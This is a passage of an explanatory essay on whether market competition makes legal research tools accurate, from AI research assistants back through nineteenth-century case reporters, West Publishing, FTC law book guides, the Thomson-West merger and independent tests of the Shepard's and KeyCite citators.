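# Whether commercial competition disciplines the accuracy of professional AI tools

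## Why competition might reward accuracy, and why it might not

Professional AI tools are programs for lawyers, doctors and other trained users whose work leaves little room for error. Their vendors compete for subscribers and commonly promise accuracy. That competition may make the tools more accurate or mainly make them look accurate. Law has the longest record, because two publishers, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters (the owner of Westlaw), have competed for decades to tell American lawyers what the law is.

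In a typical use, a lawyer asks a paid research tool how much notice a landlord in their state must give before ending a monthly lease. Within a minute, the tool returns three well-written, confidently worded paragraphs with working links to a statute and several court decisions. The lawyer still cannot tell from the screen whether the answer is right.

### What the tool does

Much American law comes from judges. A court that decides a dispute gives written reasons, and these decisions together make up case law. A precedent is an earlier decision that a later court must follow or at least weigh, and it generally binds the lower courts of the same state or federal system. Precedents can lose their force when a later court overrules, reverses, limits or criticises them, which is called negative treatment. A lawyer therefore needs to find the decisions on a point and learn what later courts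 did with them. Lawyers can find decisions through a legal research service, which sells a searchable database of decisions, statutes and commentary. They can then check each case with a citator, a service that lists the later decisions citing it and flags whether it is still good law.

The newer tools add a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a passage. It writes fluently whether or not the content is true. To tie its answers to real sources, vendors use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system first finds documents that seem relevant to the question and the language model then writes an answer from them. Either step can go wrong. For example, the search may miss the controlling decision, or return a decision from another state or an earlier decade that uses the same words.

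A hallucination is an answer that states something false or wrongly says that a source supports it. Invented cases are the most notorious kind and the easiest to catch. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, give an example that is harder to catch. Someone has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether there are 30 days to appeal. A tool could answer "yes" and cite a federal rule that sets a 30-day limit, but the next paragraph of that rule gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. The citation is real and on topic, yet a reader who relied on the answer on day 40 would give up an appeal that was still open.

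### The argument that competition works

Law firms renew their subscriptions or drop them, and a vendor that lives on renewals has a reason not to disappoint. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when that reason is strong enough. They assumed away the courts and gave managers no taste for honesty. A firm in their model can supply the quality it promised, or supply something cheaper at the same price and pocket the difference until buyers find out. Let H be the yearly profit from honest supply, over and above what the firm could earn elsewhere, C the profit from one year of cheating, and r the interest rate. The honest stream is worth H/r today and the year of cheating is worth C/(1+r). Honesty therefore pays as long as

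C/H < (1+r)/r.

At an interest rate of 5%, the right-hand side is 21, so cheating pays only if it brings in more than 21 times a normal year's honest profit.

That looks like a comfortable margin, but it depends on H being above zero. If rivals push the price down to the cost of producing good quality, the honest firm has no future profit to lose, and in the model every firm cheats. Price competition can therefore undermine competition on quality. The mechanism needs sellers with a healthy margin and a reputation worth protecting, so it is more likely to work in a market of two established publishers than among many start-ups selling at cost. Klein and Leffler also noted that a firm with many products has more at stake if buyers who are let down by one product buy less of the others. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell databases and citators alongside their AI tools, so a bad answer could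 in principle lose them more than one subscription.

Lawyers are also better able than most customers to check what they buy, because they can open a cited case and read it. Some evidence suggests that sellers treat knowledgeable buyers differently. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, report a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. Surgeons can tell which patients are knowledgeable and treat them differently, but a software vendor mostly sells the same product to everyone, so a careful minority of customers could protect the careless ones too, if that minority is large enough to matter to the vendor's income.

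Rivals are the remaining source of pressure. A competing publisher has the staff, documents and motive to find mistakes in a rival's product and tell customers about them. It is less certain how much pressure this creates in practice, because a publisher that does so invites the same scrutiny of its own product, and buyers have good reason to discount what a seller says about a competitor.

### The argument that it fails

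All of this assumes that buyers eventually notice bad quality. Economists classify goods by when buyers can judge their quality, a scheme Phillip Nelson began in 1970. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, illustrate it with clothes, which a buyer can inspect in the shop (a search good), and wine, which a buyer can judge only by drinking it (an experience good). Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot easily judge even after using it. Legal advice is one of the classic examples, according to *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation* (2014). Lawyers are usually the expert sellers in that example, but they are the buyers of AI research tools.

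An AI answer combines these kinds of good. A made-up case is an experience-good defect, because the lawyer who tries to open it finds nothing and remembers the failure. But the answer doesn't show when it has omitted an exception or failed to mention that a case was overruled. To rule out such omissions, the lawyer has to redo the research by hand, which is the work the subscription was meant to save. A user who checks everything therefore learns the tool's quality but loses most of its benefit, and one who checks little learns almost nothing about its quality.

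Large buyers face the same problem. *AI on Trial*, Stanford HAI's 2024 account of research at the university, reports that the law firm Paul Weiss tested one product for nearly a year and a half without arriving at "hard metrics". Checking the output was so involved that it "makes any efficiency gains difficult to measure".

Slow discovery changes the reputation arithmetic a good deal. Klein and Leffler's buyers learn of a bad purchase within one period and tell everyone. Suppose instead that the cheating stays hidden for n years, at a profit of C each year. The condition for honesty becomes

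C/H < 1/(1 − (1+r)^−n).

At 5%, the limit of 21 falls to about 4.6 when discovery takes five years and to about 2.6 when it takes ten. If nobody ever finds out, it falls to 1, and any saving from lower quality is worth taking. The same calculation applies to "cheating" that falls short of fraud, such as when a vendor quietly does without a second editor or releases a tool before testing it properly.

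Klein and Leffler also wrote that brand-name discipline works badly where a cheating firm can greatly expand its output at little extra cost, because the quick profit is large. This weakness is particularly relevant to software. Serving one more subscriber with an AI tool takes computing time and some support, but no additional editors.

Competition may also fail to reward careful vendors when customers cannot judge quality. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof 1970) illustrates the problem with used cars. In its model, the cars' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Each owner values a car at its quality and each buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every sale could leave both sides better off. But buyers see only the price. At a price of 1, only the owners of cars worth 1 or less to them will sell. The average car on offer is then worth only 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays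 1 for it. The same happens at every other price, and the market disappears. Legal research tools do sell, so their market has not collapsed, but a milder version of the problem may apply. If customers cannot tell careful vendors from careless ones, a careful vendor's extra spending improves the reputation of AI tools in general but does little for its own. Akerlof's remedies include guarantees, licensing and brand names, the last of which depends on how quickly customers discover poor quality, as in Klein and Leffler.

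Economists who model credence goods disagree about whether competition keeps sellers honest. In *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, Chiu and Karni (2020) modeled repair services with two competing suppliers and found no equilibrium free of fraud, though they cautioned that theirs is not a general model of such markets. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's 2006 survey is more hopeful. In theory, honest service can emerge if customers are alike, if it is efficient for the same expert to diagnose and treat, and if either the customer can verify what service the expert delivered or the law makes the expert liable for inadequate service. The last condition is a problem for AI tools. A flat subscription removes the temptation to sell unnecessary work, which is the focus of much of this literature, but it leaves the risk of what Dulleck and Kerschbamer call undertreatment, such as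 a quick, shallow answer to a question that needed a thorough one. Liability would deter undertreatment, but the harm from a missed deadline or a lost motion falls first on the client, and then on the lawyer, who answers to the court for what they file. The vendor keeps the subscription fee either way, unless a contract or a court makes it share the loss.

### Why silence might give a bad vendor away

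Competition might still reward accuracy, because vendors can measure it even if buyers may not be able to, and a vendor with good results has good reason to publish them. Economists call the consequence unraveling. In an invented example, three vendors know their own scores on a test of 100 legal questions: A gets 90 right, B gets 70 and C gets 50. Buyers know the three scores but not which vendor earned which, and they will pay $100 a year for each correct answer they expect.

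If all three vendors stay silent, buyers expect the average, 70, and pay each vendor $7,000. Vendor A gains by publishing, since a proven 90 is worth $9,000. Buyers then know that the two silent vendors average 60, and they pay $6,000 for a tool from either one. Now B gains by publishing, because its 70 is worth $7,000. Buyers can then work out that C, the only vendor still silent, must be the one with 50, and they pay it $5,000, the same as it would get if it published.

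Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that the logic holds even without a competitor. In his example, a single seller of boxed apples may keep quiet about the number in a box but may not lie. Buyers take a label of "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven, and they assume that a box with no label is empty. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who holds several facts about a product and may conceal any of them. The buyer assumes that whatever is missing is unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

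This result depends on demanding conditions. If the market for professional AI met them, vendors would publish their error rates, those that did not would lose customers, and nobody would need outside testers.

Grossman's theorem requires that disclosures can be checked, and he acknowledged that it fails when disclosure is costly. He contrasted facts anyone can check, such as a number of apples, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can verify because "best" has no fixed meaning. Claims about accuracy in legal research are much closer to the doctor's boast, because someone must choose the questions, decide what counts as an error and pay lawyers to grade the answers. A vendor that does all this itself can choose questions that its product answers well.

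Buyers must also know that the vendor has measured its error rate. A vendor that has never measured it has no bad figure to hide, but buyers cannot distinguish it from one that measured the rate and disliked the result. Vendors can therefore use ignorance as an acceptable excuse for not publishing a figure, which may suit them.

Buyers' attention and tastes also affect what sellers disclose. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the available facts, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A busy law firm that reads one page of a brochure is in a similar position. Law firms may also have different priorities, with one caring most about tax law and another about speed. Hotz and Xiao (2006) showed in *Strategic Information Disclosure* that when buyers weigh a product's attributes differently, a seller of high or low quality may withhold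 information even though disclosure costs nothing.

Buyers' suspicion seems the most fragile condition. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested it in a simple laboratory game in which senders held private information and receivers had to act on what they heard. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and without repeated feedback many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. People who use credence goods ordinarily lack such feedback. Full unraveling is uncommon enough outside the laboratory that Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, made its absence one of the main theoretical questions of their review.

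Grossman also considered warranties, for cases where quality is hard to verify but failure is easy to observe. A seller confident in its product can promise to pay if it fails, and rational buyers will suspect any seller that promises less. A research vendor could in principle cover losses from wrong answers. Grossman was surprised that sellers do not use warranties more, and remarked that burglar alarm sellers do not offer theft insurance.

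### What accuracy earns

The two arguments can be compared using a hypothetical example. A vendor can cut its tool's errors sharply by spending $2 million a year on editors and testing. Its rival has 1,000 subscribers, each paying $10,000 a year, and the vendor's only gain from the improvement is the revenue from those who switch.

| Subscribers who can see the difference | Switch (30% of those) | Yearly gain | Yearly cost |
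|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (5%) | 15 | $150,000 | $2,000,000 |
| 1,000 (100%) | 300 | $3,000,000 | $2,000,000 |

Being more accurate loses the vendor $1.85 million a year in the first case and makes it $1 million in the second. The tool and its users' loyalty are the same in both rows. Stronger loyalty to quality would not make the first case profitable, since all 50 observant subscribers together bring in only $500,000. At a switching rate of 30%, the improvement pays for itself only when about two-thirds of subscribers can see it.

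Suppose further that the errors cost the 1,000 subscribers and their clients an average of $4,000 each a year. Removing even half of that harm would cover the $2 million, so the improvement could well be worthwhile for users as a group but still a bad investment for the vendor. By contrast, all 1,000 subscribers can see an advertising campaign that promises accuracy, and if it wins over 40 of them, it earns the vendor $400,000 without removing any errors.

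The example leaves out a good deal, such as the subscribers the vendor would lose if its own quality slipped, and real switching rates may be very different from 30%. But it suggests questions to ask about an actual market. Could buyers see the errors, or only after something went wrong in court or in a patient's care? Did the vendor, the professional, or the client or patient suffer the consequences? Who measured accuracy, and did they sell one of the products tested? After a measurement was published, did the vendor change the product, the advertising, or neither?

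## Case reports and law book sales in the age of print

The wording of a court decision is the easiest legal information to check, because a reader can compare the printed version with the court's own copy. If competition rewards accuracy anywhere in legal publishing, it should do so there. But for most of the nineteenth century, publishers of American decisions had few competitors.

### Reporters and their reviewers

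A reporter was a lawyer who collected a court's decisions, summarised the facts and arguments, and sold the result in volumes known as reports. Ephraim Kirby compiled one of the first American volumes, for Connecticut, in 1789. Danner's *More than Decisions*, a study of magazine reviews of these books, found that most reporters had little or no competition within their jurisdictions and wide discretion over what to print. Their volumes usually appeared well after the decisions. By one count Danner cites, the number of volumes grew from 5 in 1801 to 2,000 in 1871.

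The reviewers did look for errors. In 1806 the *Monthly Anthology* ended its review of Ephraim Williams's Massachusetts reports with a long list of mistakes that Williams had missed. A year later it found the next reporter, Dudley Tyng, more exact, and credited its own criticism for the change. Benjamin Howard, who became the reporter of the US Supreme Court in 1843, padded his first volume with material including his business card. The *Pennsylvania Law Journal* thought his second volume better and credited the reviews. But by 1855 another journal was calling his reports "scandalously deficient". It objected particularly to his indexes, because publishers of digests (subject guides to the decisions) relied on them, so a mistake could spread to other books.

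Public criticism seems to have influenced some reporters, although the evidence comes largely from magazines judging the effect of reviews like their own. Customers had little other leverage, because a lawyer who needed Massachusetts decisions bought the Massachusetts volume, good or bad. The Supreme Court's decisions for one term were an exception, because Howard's predecessor, Richard Peters, brought out a competing volume, which the *Western Law Journal* judged "much superior to its official rival". Pay could also give reporters the wrong incentive. In 1843 a reviewer repeated a charge that two Pennsylvania reporters, who earned a fixed sum for each volume, had put the number of volumes ahead of their duty.

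Peters had already helped make such competition possible. He had sold a cheap, condensed edition of earlier reporters' volumes, and one of those reporters, Henry Wheaton, sued him. In *Wheaton v. Peters* (1834), the Supreme Court held that no reporter could own a copyright in its written opinions. Any publisher could now print the judges' words, so each had to compete on something else, such as speed, price or useful notes.

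### What West and its rivals offered

John B. West was a travelling salesman in Minnesota whose customers included frontier lawyers. He set up as a bookseller in 1872, when, according to *West Publishing Co*, a company history, no publisher reported cases both quickly and fully. In 1876 he and his brother started *The Syllabi*, a weekly paper of Minnesota decisions. West promoted reliability from the start, along with speed and completeness. According to JURIST's *First West law reports published* (2009), the paper promised to be "prompt, interesting, full, and at all times thoroughly reliable".

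The paper grew into the National Reporter System, regional series that covered the federal and state appellate courts by 1887. West published every decision and left readers to judge which mattered. Danner describes the new private reports as quicker, relatively cheap and more standardised than the official ones. West's editors also wrote headnotes, which summarised each point of law in a decision, and sorted them by subject in a digest. A lawyer with one useful case could look up its subject heading and find decisions on the same point from other states. The American Bar Association endorsed the classification in 1898, according to the ABA Journal's *John B. West brings case law to lawyers with the Syllabi*.

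Other publishers tried regional series of their own, such as the *Eastern Reporter* and the *West Coast Reporter*, but West outlasted them. The Lawyers' Co-operative Publishing Company of Rochester, New York, instead printed a selection of cases that its editors considered important and added annotations, essays that gathered other decisions on the same question. Its customers had fewer cases to sift than West's did, but they relied on the editors not to leave out anything that mattered. West's promise of full coverage was easier to test, since a customer could check a court's list of decisions against the volumes but had no comparable list for judging a selection.

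The two firms also fought in court over how far one could use the other's work. In *West Pub. Co. v. Lawyers' Co-op. Pub. Co.* (1894), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of New York said that anyone could write a digest of the opinions in West's reports, but that a competitor could use West's own editorial work only to check the accuracy of the competitor's digest paragraphs after writing them. Copyright law therefore let rivals check their work against each other's books, but the checking was private and customers need not have learned the results.

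West became a critic of the system he had built. He left the company in 1899 and founded a competing law book firm within three weeks. Above the Law's *Litigation Revives The Strange Tragic Tale Of John West*, which draws on research by the law professor Robert Jarvis, describes a speech West gave to law librarians in 1908. He called for ending unofficial reporters, the basis of his old company's business, and replacing them with prompt official reports. He also attacked the "false theory" that a changing body of cases could fit "a rigid classification".

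West was a competitor and had an interest in saying so, but the weakness he identified is real. If editors have to file a new legal idea under an old heading, a lawyer may never find the case, even if every word of the report is correct. West's complaints, as Above the Law recounts them, were about duplicate publishing and poor classification, not misprinted decisions. Lawyers of the period also complained regularly about the number of law books. The magazine reviews that had listed reporters' errors largely disappeared in the 1880s. Reviewers may have had less to criticise once reports were standardised, but buyers also lost an outside check on quality just as one publisher was becoming dominant.

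### Who corrected the text

LLRX's *Legal Research* (2002), an article marking an anniversary of the National Reporter System, says that early reports were full of errors and that West worked with the courts to correct them. More detailed evidence came from a 1990s lawsuit. HyperLaw, a small publisher of decisions on CD-ROM, wanted to copy decisions from West's volumes without the headnotes and other summaries. West claimed copyright in its other changes to the text, so it had to explain what its editors did.

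According to the Second Circuit's *Matthew Bender & Co. v. West Publ'g Co* (1998), West's editors standardised the names of parties and courts, added the names of lawyers, noted later orders in the same case, and completed or replaced citations. Samson's summary of the trial court's ruling, *Matthew Bender & Company, Inc. v. West Publishing Company*, adds that they checked the accuracy of the citations in the courts' own opinions. West also corrected the text of the opinions. It first claimed that these corrections were creative, then dropped the claim. The appeals court presumed it did so because the corrections were either trivial, such as spelling and punctuation, or nearly always approved by the courts. The appeals court's opinion has no count of the corrections, so it shows that West edited carefully but not how many serious errors it caught.

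The opinion gives the example of *Roulette v. City of Seattle*, a decision West printed in 1996. Six months later the court made substantial changes to it, and West reprinted the whole decision with the changes in a later volume. A lawyer who had only the first volume would have been relying on wording the court had replaced.

The editing also served West's commercial interests. West instructed its editors to add a Westlaw citation wherever a court had cited LEXIS, the competing online service, and sometimes to remove the LEXIS citation. Readers could still find the case, but they were more likely to look for it on Westlaw.

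West lost the case by two votes to one. The majority praised the editors' "scholarly labor and care" but held that their choices were too routine for copyright. It wrote that "faithfulness to the public-domain original is the dominant editorial value" in editing court opinions. A competitor could therefore copy West's corrected text without paying for the corrections. Judge Sweet, dissenting, warned that the incentive to do such work "would largely evaporate".

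His warning is plausible for the text of decisions, since a publisher gains little from accuracy that its rivals can copy at once. But the ruling did not affect West's headnotes and classification, so West kept an exclusive product to sell. HyperLaw argued that federal courts gave West corrections that they did not give other publishers. If so, this access was part of the reason West's text was better.

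Mistakes can persist for a long time even in text that anyone can compare with the original. Access to Law's *Lessons the Federal Courts Might Learn from Westlaw's Prolonged Data Processing Error* describes a notice that Thomson Reuters, by then West's owner, sent to customers in April 2016. The company's software had dropped words from decisions published online and in print since November 2014. The company first listed some 600 affected cases, expanded the list to more than 2,500 within a week, and later revised the number downward. It posted corrected versions with the missing words highlighted.

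Dewey B Strategic (2016), a blog on legal information, gave the company credit for letting customers judge whether the errors mattered. It also recalled that publishers of printed treatises had often sent out replacement pages to glue over bad ones. So publishers did disclose and repair some errors when those errors were specific and easy to prove. They also advertised such work. An undated LexisNexis brochure, *Case Law & Shepard's Editorial Process*, presents the corrections its editors made with the courts as a reason to "trust the accuracy of cases".

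### The Federal Trade Commission's guides

Most law books were not case reports, and buyers had other complaints about how publishers sold them. In 1969 Raymond Taylor, the librarian of the North Carolina Supreme Court, published an article titled *Law Book Consumers Need Protection*. The Federal Trade Commission's *Rescission of Guides for the Law Book Industry* (2000) lists his allegations. He said publishers put new titles and binders on old material, falsely described books as "new" or "revised or enlarged", and misstated which jurisdictions a book applied to. He also said they added barely related volumes to sets customers had agreed to receive automatically, and that some concealed prices or stopped issuing the supplements that kept a book current.

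Several of these practices affected accuracy. A book that was correct when printed becomes wrong if the legislature changes a rule it states, and a lawyer who buys old text under a new title may not realise how old the information is. These were allegations, but the customers they concerned were unusually capable and included professional librarians. Experienced buyers could often recognise a repackaged book once they opened it, but they had already bought it by then.

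Taylor urged the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, to set standards for the industry. The American Association of Law Libraries and other representatives of buyers also asked it to act. The Commission adopted its Guides for the Law Book Industry on 8 August 1975, and they took effect eight months later. The guides advised publishers on how to comply with the existing federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices.

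The Federal Trade Commission's *Request for Comment Concerning the Guides for the Law Book Industry* (1999) summarises all 17 guides. Sellers were to state prices, say how often a work would receive supplements and what these would cost, and name the earlier version of any revised book. If they planned to replace an unsupplemented work within a year, they were to tell buyers and offer a refund or credit. Supplements were to be dated, and automatic shipments were to contain only material essential to keeping a set usable. Sellers were also not to misrepresent a book as up to date or misstate its jurisdiction.

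None of the guides called for publishers to disclose how often their books misstated the law. They mostly covered facts that a publisher already knew and a buyer could verify, such as a date, a price or an earlier title. If Taylor's account was right, many publishers did not volunteer such facts, although by Grossman's reasoning they should have done so without a regulator, because buyers would assume the worst about any seller who kept quiet.

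The Commission reviewed the guides in 1999 and received five comments, from two librarians, the library association, an association of law schools and a lawyer who taught part-time. All five wanted to keep the guides, and four reported continuing problems. Linda DeVaun, a librarian at a Chicago law firm, said that advertisements did not explain how electronic versions differed from the printed books.

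The Commission nevertheless withdrew the guides on 19 January 2000. It considered them too detailed and said that it could still prosecute deception without them. Several of the guides merely told publishers not to make false claims, which the law already prohibited. The Commission also saw no reason to single out law books, and suggested that associations of buyers or publishers write their own standards. Its remaining argument, that the guides failed to cover electronic products and licensing, was weaker because this was also a reason to update them, as several of the comments had proposed.

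### From many publishers to two

By then, far fewer publishers were competing. The larger publishers bought up smaller ones, and Thomson, a Canadian company, acquired Lawyers' Co-operative. West had gained a strong new rival in 1973, when Mead Data Central introduced LEXIS, which *Copyright Protection for Citations to a Law Reporter* calls the first successfully marketed computerised legal research system. LEXIS gave users the text of decisions along with citations to West's printed volumes. West followed with its own online service, Westlaw.

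In February 1996 Thomson agreed to buy West for about $3.42 billion. The federal government and seven states sued that June, after negotiating a settlement. The Department of Justice's *United States of America vs. The Thomson Corporation and West Publishing Company* (1996) sets out their case. The two companies sold the only two annotated editions of the federal statutes, which add summaries of the cases interpreting each law. They were also the only sources of printed material with similar editorial additions in eight other markets, such as California statutes and Wisconsin case law.

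The government measured concentration by adding up the squares of the sellers' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and a market split equally between two sellers scores 5,000. The merger would have raised the score by between 959 and 4,234 points in the nine markets. Combining two publishers that each had 46% of sales, for example, would produce an increase at the top of that range.

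The plaintiffs alleged in their complaint that the two companies competed vigorously on price and quality, and that the companies' products had improved as a result. This is the most direct claim in this history that competition made legal publications better. The plaintiffs settled the case without a trial, and the published statement contains no measurements of quality to support the claim.

The government said a new publisher was unlikely to replace the lost competition because it would need a historical collection of cases, editors whose work lawyers would accept as reliable, and West's page numbers. Courts commonly expected lawyers to cite those page numbers, and West claimed copyright in them. A newcomer with more accurate text would therefore still have been at a disadvantage.

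The settlement let the merger proceed but required Thomson to sell 51 publications, including its annotated federal statutes, its edition of Supreme Court decisions and Auto-Cite, a citator that it licensed to LEXIS. Thomson also had to license West's page numbers to any publisher, for at most nine cents per 1,000 characters of text in the first year. At the maximum rate, a newcomer with 100,000 decisions of 20,000 characters each would have paid $180,000 in the first year for each format, such as CD-ROM, and $260,000 by the third. The judgment became final in March 1997, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. The Thomson Corp. and West Publishing Co*.

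The page numbers soon became less of an obstacle, because the appeals court held in a companion ruling to the HyperLaw decision that CD-ROM publishers could refer to them without infringing West's copyright (Department of Justice, *Statement by Assistant Attorney General Joel Klein on Bender v. West Decision*, 1998).

*Merging West and Thomson* (2005), a statistical study in a law library journal, found a significant increase in the price of the combined company's legal serials after the merger, despite the required sales. In Klein and Leffler's model, higher profits give a publisher more to lose by disappointing its customers, so the increase did not necessarily harm accuracy. But dissatisfied customers had fewer competitors to switch to. The government's 1996 statement had already described Westlaw and LEXIS as the two largest comprehensive online services, with no adequate substitute in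 print, on CD-ROM or on the internet. LexisNexis now publishes both the annotated federal statutes and the Supreme Court edition that Thomson had to sell, so part of the remedy strengthened the only other large competitor.

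## Accuracy claims and independent tests of Shepard's and KeyCite

Anyone can check a publisher's copy of a decision against the court's original, but there is no such reference for whether the decision is still good law. Someone has to read what later courts wrote about it and judge how much of it is still valid. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell that judgement through their citators, Shepard's and KeyCite, and since the late 1990s lawyers have been able to look up the same case in both.

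### How a flag gets onto a case

In Iowa, for example, the rule in *Wax v. Des Moines Asphalt Paving Corp.* (1935) allowed a worker who suffered sunstroke or a similar injury to collect compensation only if the job had raised the risk above what the general public faced. The Iowa Supreme Court renounced this "increased risk" rule in *Hanson v. Reichelt* (1990), another sunstroke case. After that, a worker needed to show only that the job carried the risk, even if other people outdoors faced it too.

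When a decision like *Hanson* arrives, the publisher puts the text online and identifies the earlier cases it cites. Editors with legal training then read how the court used each one. The court may have followed an earlier case, criticised it, overruled it or distinguished it, meaning it found that the case did not fit the facts at hand. The editor records this treatment as a label on that pair of cases, known as a citing relationship. The labels determine which coloured symbol a lawyer sees beside the older case.

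Dan Dabney of Westlaw described KeyCite's routine to a meeting of librarians, according to Szymczak's *The Great Citator Debate* (1999). He said editors added a case's direct history (what happened to the same lawsuit on appeal) within four hours. They aimed to add its treatment by unrelated cases within 24 to 48 hours, but this could take three or four days in busy periods. A program moved opinions with suspicious phrases to the top of the editors' lists. The program was right about half the time, and the editors read every case anyway.

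KeyCite's red flag means that a case is no longer good law on at least one point, and its yellow flag marks less serious negative history. Shepard's has more symbols. A LexisNexis article, *Shepard's Outshines KeyCite as Reliable Citation Service for Legal Research* (Hay, 2024), lists a red stop sign for strong negative treatment such as overruling, an orange Q for doubtful validity, and a yellow triangle for possible negative treatment. Green and blue symbols mark positive or neutral treatment.

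Mistakes can happen at every step. An editor may overlook a case that the court discusses only in a footnote, or may not have read the opinion by the time a lawyer checks the older case. Choosing a label can also be difficult. *Hanson* renounced a rule without using the word "overrule". KeyCite's editors marked *Wax* as abrogated by *Hanson*, while Shepard's marked it as criticised, a label Shepard's also uses when the later court has no power to change the precedent.

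Errors are harder for citators to catch when a new decision undermines an earlier case without mentioning it. *Mincey*, an Iowa lightning case, had relied on *Wax*, but *Hanson* did not cite *Mincey*, so both citators continued to show it as good law. In 2003 Alan Wolf and Lynn Wishart used these cases to describe a hypothetical lawyer whose client had been struck by lightning at work. She finds *Mincey*, sees no warning and turns the client away, although the rule that defeated the claim in *Mincey* is no longer law.

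She could have found the problem in the table of authorities, a separate report that lists the cases *Mincey* relied on, each with its own flag. But the table covers only the cases a decision cites directly, so it can miss problems further back in the chain. Wolf and Wishart gave the example of *Alexander*, a 1943 California decision that the state's supreme court overruled in 1999. A 1981 decision, *Alta Loma*, had relied on *Alexander*, and a 1993 decision, *Cal-Air*, cited *Alta Loma* for the same rule without mentioning *Alexander*. For *Alta Loma*, the warning was one of 34 entries in the table of authorities. For *Cal-Air*, neither the citator's symbol nor the table showed the problem.

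When Wolf and Wishart asked, both publishers acknowledged that their citators did not flag cases that a ruling undermined without citing. Dabney replied that identifying those cases was a job for judges and scholars, and that flagging all of them would produce "a great proliferation of meaningless red flags". Wolf and Wishart agreed about the red flags but proposed a new colour for such cases. Thomson Reuters added an orange warning of this kind, KeyCite Overruling Risk, in 2018.

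### A century of Shepard's, then a rival

Lawyers needed such warnings long before national publishers existed. According to the State Bar of Michigan, the Maine lawyer Simon Greenleaf based an argument in 1807 on an English decision without knowing that it was no longer good law. He later compiled *Overruled Cases*, which appeared from 1821 to 1856 and drew criticism for omitting cases.

Frank Shepard, a publishing salesman, started his citation service in the 1870s. He printed lists of later citations on gummed slips for lawyers to paste into their books. The service had competitors, such as Auto-Cite, but none replaced it as the standard national citator in print. Hay, writing for the company that now owns the product, calls it the only American service of its kind for a century after it began. Law teachers still tell students to "Shepardize" a case.

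Shepard's was originally available on both LEXIS and Westlaw, so the two services had little reason to compete on the accuracy of their main citator. That changed in the late 1990s, when Reed Elsevier, the owner of LexisNexis, bought Shepard's and Westlaw faced losing it. Westlaw launched KeyCite in 1997. Bloomberg Law later added a third citator, BCite.

The new rivalry quickly improved features that customers could see. LLRX's *New Shepard's vs. KeyCite* (1999) reports that LexisNexis expanded Shepard's coverage of unpublished decisions and law reviews, which answered a claim in KeyCite's advertising. At the 1999 meeting, Westlaw said that KeyCite covered more than 600 law journals, against about 400 for the web version of Shepard's. The librarians liked KeyCite's green stars, which show how fully a later case discusses an earlier one. LexisNexis offered keyword searching within a list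 of citing cases and promised to provide negative history as quickly as Westlaw did.

One improvement directly affected accuracy. In the older LexisNexis software, a lawyer who looked up a trial court's decision could easily miss that the Supreme Court had later vacated it, because the entry read only "same case". Szymczak found that the web version made the Supreme Court's action much clearer and saved customers from paying for a second search. Competition, or the new technology that came with it, fixed some dangerous displays. A librarian could discover these faults by trying out the product, but could not see at a demonstration how often editors had chosen the wrong label.

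### What the slogans promise

Paul Hellyer, a librarian at William & Mary Law School, collected the vendors' slogans for his 2018 comparison of three citators. Kristina Niedringhaus quotes several in her review of his study for Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss recent scholarship. Shepard's was advertised with the question "Is it good law?" and the answer "Shepardize® and be sure." Thomson Reuters called KeyCite "the industry's most complete and accurate citator" and told users they could be "confident you're relying on valid law". Bloomberg promised only that BCite's indicators were easy to use and would immediately show how other cases had treated a case.

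The Shepard's slogan offers certainty. KeyCite's slogan also claims that it is better than its competitors, which requires evidence about the competitors' accuracy as well as KeyCite's. Bloomberg's wording is more modest and concerns convenience.

People inside the companies knew that checking a case was more complicated than the advertisements implied. Dabney wrote to Wolf and Wishart that West had a strong tendency "to oversimplify matters in our promotional literature". He was not responsible for marketing, but he thought it was often justifiable to make "generalizations that are not entirely accurate, for either marketing or pedagogical reasons".

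In the 1997 edition of *How to Shepardize*, LexisNexis told users to check both a case and the cases it relied on, which would have caught the problem with *Mincey*. Later editions left this advice out. Jane Morris, a LexisNexis director, attributed the cut to "marketplace pressures" from students, teachers and practising lawyers who wanted shorter guides. Here customer demand worked against accuracy, because the shorter guides lacked advice that customers needed. Even so, the publishers' staff were frank with outsiders who asked a precise question, and Morris offered to pass the article to the people who wrote the guides.

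Lawyers seem to have believed the advertising. Kirschenfeld's *Yellow Flag Fever* (2016) cites Wolf and Wishart for substantial anecdotal evidence that lawyers accept the publishers' claims more or less without question. Wolf and Wishart's own survey was small and informal, so it is weak evidence of how common the belief was. But lawyers have a strong reason to use a citator whatever its error rate. Niedringhaus notes that she and many other teachers and judges have warned that failing to use one could lead to a reprimand, discipline or a malpractice claim.

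### Hellyer's test

Filevine, a vendor that now sells a competing citator, describes Hellyer's method in its *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis*. Hellyer began with 73 published decisions that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, issued in January 1984. He looked up each decision in Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite and collected the 357 citing relationships that at least one of them had marked as negative. He then read the later opinions and judged whether the treatment was really negative and whether each citator had described it acceptably.

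All three citators labeled the treatment negative in only 53 of the 357 relationships, or 15%. They gave the same kind of negative treatment in about 11%. Hellyer wrote that the results "depend mainly on which citator you happen to be using".

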